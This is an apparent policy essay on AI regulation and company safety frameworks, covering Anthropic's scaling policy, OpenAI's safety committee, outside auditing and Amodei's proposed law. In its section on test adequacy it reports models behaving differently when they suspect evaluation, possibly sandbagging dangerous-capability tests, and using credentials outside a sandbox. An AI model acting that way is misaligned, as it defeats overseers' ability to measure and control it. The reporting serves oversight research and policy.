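This defence works best for governments that are undecided about the risks. It is less convincing for the United States, whose president has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". He objects to international control, and another scientific report would not address that objection.

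Some technical work probably has to come before a strong treaty. If two countries agree to limit how they train AI, each will want proof that the other is complying, and inspectors would need a way to check what computers in a foreign data centre are doing. Narayan said in October that Britain would explore how its hardware expertise could help with this kind of verification. A domestic law depends less on such technology, because a national regulator can demand documents and punish companies that lie. A government could therefore reasonably wait for better verification before joining a treaty and still pass an incident-reporting law at home.

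### The four questions for Britain, Australia and the shared bodies

| | Britain | Australia | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a binding decision promised or scheduled? | Yes: the 2024 manifesto promised regulation, and ministers twice planned a bill | Proposed in 2024 without a date; legislation now expected in early 2027 | No treaty; only non-binding risk thresholds, hoped for by February 2025 |
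| Did those responsible cite unfinished technical work? | Yes in 2023 and early 2024; mainly other reasons since | Partly: the Productivity Commission wanted reviews of existing law first | Not as the main reason; the United States objects to international control |
| Did a comparable rule without such work move sooner? | Partly: the cyber security bill is before Parliament, but a reporting duty on AI developers has not moved | No clear comparison | Partly: the Council of Europe's convention, which has much weaker duties |
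| What was the outcome by December 2026? | No government bill; the promise is overdue | Mandatory guardrails dropped, then narrower duties announced but not enacted | No binding limits; a G20 compact planned for November 2027 |

Britain's case is unresolved because the government has neither kept its promise to legislate nor withdrawn it. If ministers say in their reply to the Commons committee that a bill must wait for the G20 standards UK AISI is now helping to write, they will have returned to Sunak's reason for delay, but this time they will be postponing a law the government has promised.

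## How AI developers use evaluations and safety committees

Where no law requires a test, the developer decides whether to run one and what to do about the result. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks that describe how they will make these decisions, more than twice as many as at the start of that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

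### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is among the most detailed frameworks. A decision under it goes through four stages:

1. The company defines a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Staff evaluate the models, collect other evidence and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months.
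3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release.
4. The company adds safeguards, restricts who can use the model or holds it back.

No test score settles the matter automatically. Anthropic's early policy relied on evaluations fixed in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a broader argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance. Anthropic thus gave up fixed tests, the kind of trigger that would be easiest to write into law.

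At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created to help keep it to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose.

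### The biological weapons decision on Mythos 5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon, from design to dispersal, without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

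Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, describes the models' tests and risks. The company treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2, though it acknowledged that this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reworded the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording described a model that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model that can substitute for world-leading specialists. Mythos 5, as Anthropic described it, seems closer to the old threshold than to the new one. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and the new wording is more precise. But the company writes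 the threshold, runs many of the tests and judges the results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether new wording clarifies the threshold or changes it to suit the company.

Crossing the CB-2 threshold would not necessarily have stopped the release. Under the July policy, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats. The policy includes security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers only as a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

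Anthropic relies on the split between Fable and Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

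The company also decided that Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat when there are three releases in five months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

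### The promise to stop

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic retained the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), pledging not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

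Anthropic dropped that general commitment on 24 February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The company argues in the policy that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

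Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards, which is when a commitment to stop would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't have to. It also expects to often know too little about its rivals to be sure whether either situation applies.

Anthropic has loosened its commitment to stop, but the policy's disclosure and review requirements have become stricter. The company now has to publish regular Risk Reports and show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. About once a year, another outside organisation checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

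A company can still pause training without having promised to. In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

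### Committees that can stop a release

OpenAI reorganised its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The Decoder reported that the committee shared its power to delay a release with the full board. OpenAI later wanted to restructure its for-profit business. California's attorney general could have opposed the restructuring because he supervises charities. His *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records the conditions on which he agreed not to object.

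The memorandum confirms that the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so it can overrule a reassuring test result. The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract that gives it an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. Its members must consider only OpenAI's mission in these decisions, not shareholders' financial interests.

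The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may attend meetings of the company's board but can't be a member of it. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition, that the chair and at least one other nonprofit director had to be off the company's board within a year. The other committee members may serve on both boards.

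California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI therefore can't simply abolish the committee's power as it could an ordinary internal rule. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but material changes to that authority are also possible and require only advance notice. A court might have to decide how far OpenAI could go in changing it.

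The attorney general can defend the committee's power, but the memorandum gives him no right to overrule the members if they approve a dangerous model. It also doesn't require them to publish their decisions, so outsiders may not learn whether they have ever refused a release. Even so, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the company, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal.

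The Expert Advisory Panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, is purely advisory. It gave "technical feedback only" on the November 2025 update. It could not stop a developer from releasing a model, even if all its members thought the model was too dangerous to release.

| Body | Power over a release | Who can protect or change that power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually make the final decision | Anthropic's board, which approves changes to the policy |
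| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve the Risk Report if the case depends heavily on marginal risk | The board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | OpenAI's nonprofit, but California's attorney general can go to court over the memorandum |
| Expert Advisory Panel | None | Not applicable |

### What outside evaluators are allowed to see

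Most outside assessments use only public information and products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that when developers do share confidential information, it is usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators may publish. It could, for example, give evaluators a few days with a model instead of a month, or leave out a more powerful version that its own staff use.

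Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which evaluators depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they would benefit from more auditing, but they also know from experience how companies restrict access.

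A developer's openness to outside testing can change between releases. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without tests by UK AISI. Two months later, it released Mythos 5.2 after tests by UK AISI, the company Frontier Design, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public Risk Report leaves out important information. The reviewers then see almost everything and have 30 days to write public comments. For a less capable model, the company doesn't need a review unless the trust asks for one.

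In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by placing outside evaluators inside each company. They would have access similar to an employee's and would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the approach too. Embedded evaluators would be harder to mislead, but unless a law protects their access, the company can withdraw it.

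Developers also work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It helps members share safety research and information about threats, and it publishes guidance on evaluations and safety frameworks. This can spread good methods faster than a regulator could. But the Forum depends on the companies it advises and has no legal power to make them follow its guidance or delay a model's release.

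### Are the tests good enough for a legal trigger?

Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024) made the familiar case against premature regulation and added that research alone might take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks. But he wanted companies to adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them instead of waiting, and he wanted policymakers to encourage this.

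Evidence from 2026 supports his concern about immature tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass the test and then cause harm in ordinary use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of the situations it suspects are tests and in 20% of the situations it thinks are real. If it suspects 96% of its tests, evaluators will measure a failure rate of about 1.8%. A law that prohibited releasing models with a measured failure rate above 5% would allow this model's release, although its failure rate in real use could be 20%.

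The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can suspect a test and act as it would anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), discusses a more demanding measure. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its own behavioural tests and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need that estimate to interpret a score.

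Anthropic's containment results have the same problem. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also more often expressed suspicion of being tested than those of earlier Claude models. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests, and Anthropic says the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

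Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, summarises a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic warned that models could also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve their chances of release. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that even when a model isn't deliberately underperforming, its score can depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended.

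Tests can also exaggerate a danger. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out help with biological weapons. A law that based restrictions on those tests might have restricted models that gave novices little practical help.

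However, the trial is weak evidence about current models. A sample of 153 people could be too small to detect a modest effect, and how much a model helps novices is a poor guide to how much it would help a well-funded team of experts. The results also came out after developers had released stronger models, so lawmakers who waited for this kind of evidence would usually be at least one model generation behind.

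These problems make it unwise to put a single test score into a statute. They don't affect the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, such as requiring companies to publish a safety framework, admit inspectors or report serious incidents. An inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it described, who saw the results and whether managers overruled their staff, even if nobody is sure what the scores mean. Incident reports also help to check evaluations, because they show how models behave outside tests.

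Such duties don't stop a dangerous release, so somebody would still need the power to block one. A law could let a regulator weigh all the evidence, as Anthropic's chief executive does now. If the evidence is good enough to justify releasing a model, it is hard to argue that it could never justify refusing. The regulator's job is harder because its reasons must survive a challenge in court. Anthropic supports something similar in its own policy, where it says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

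### What Amodei wants from the law

Anthropic used to ask for much less. In June 2025 Amodei called for a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Leading companies already did this voluntarily, but he argued that their incentives might change as models became more powerful. A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that transparency laws were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". He also accepted that good policies had been hard to design before anyone knew what form AI's effects would take.

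On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News gives the details:

- Companies would assess risks before release and also when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or outside organisations it approves, would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use.
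- Companies would have to admit the embedded evaluators he had proposed in September.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could also block training or deployment if a model reached a set level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards.

Federal law would be a minimum, and states could be stricter in many areas. A company that followed the rules could still be liable for damage its carelessness caused.

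Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. The difference fits the company's argument about competition, since a long wait puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must wait too.

Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the phrase about the November plan. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, argues that large firms can afford compliance more easily than new competitors and have more influence over common standards. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in how investors and officials saw it.

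The details of the plan only partly support the charge. The plan would spare small companies far from the frontier, and a waiting period would delay the leading developers. A company seeking protection would also be more likely to want federal rules that override state laws and shield it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. The charge is stronger for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would suddenly need auditors, evaluators and expensive security. Legislators could reduce that risk by barring companies from writing the standards or choosing the auditors.

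Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's plan by saying that only a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control would be enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### From company practice to law

Companies' voluntary safety frameworks gave legislators a model they could copy. GovAI describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 is the clearest example. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and two years later California required large developers to publish one and follow it.

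However, California copied the duty to have a framework but not Anthropic's promise to stop, which the company dropped less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic also handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Because SB 53 makes companies keep the promises in their frameworks, it also gives them a reason to promise less.

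There is less evidence that developers' frameworks have kept laws from passing. President Trump's September accord with six companies used voluntary controls in place of legislation, but he opposed binding rules anyway. Anthropic now cites the lack of regulation as a reason it can't keep a strict promise alone. Its framework therefore supports the case for a law, although other companies and politicians can still cite it as proof that the industry is regulating itself.

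The answers to the four questions are mixed. Anthropic promised a conditional pause, but it never scheduled a binding decision and had no power to make one. It said it abandoned fixed evaluations because the tests were immature, but it attributed abandoning the pause to competition and a lack of regulation. Disclosure duties, which need less technical work, were the first to become law in California and New York. Amodei wants a general power to block dangerous training, but in the United States this was still a proposal as of early December 2026.
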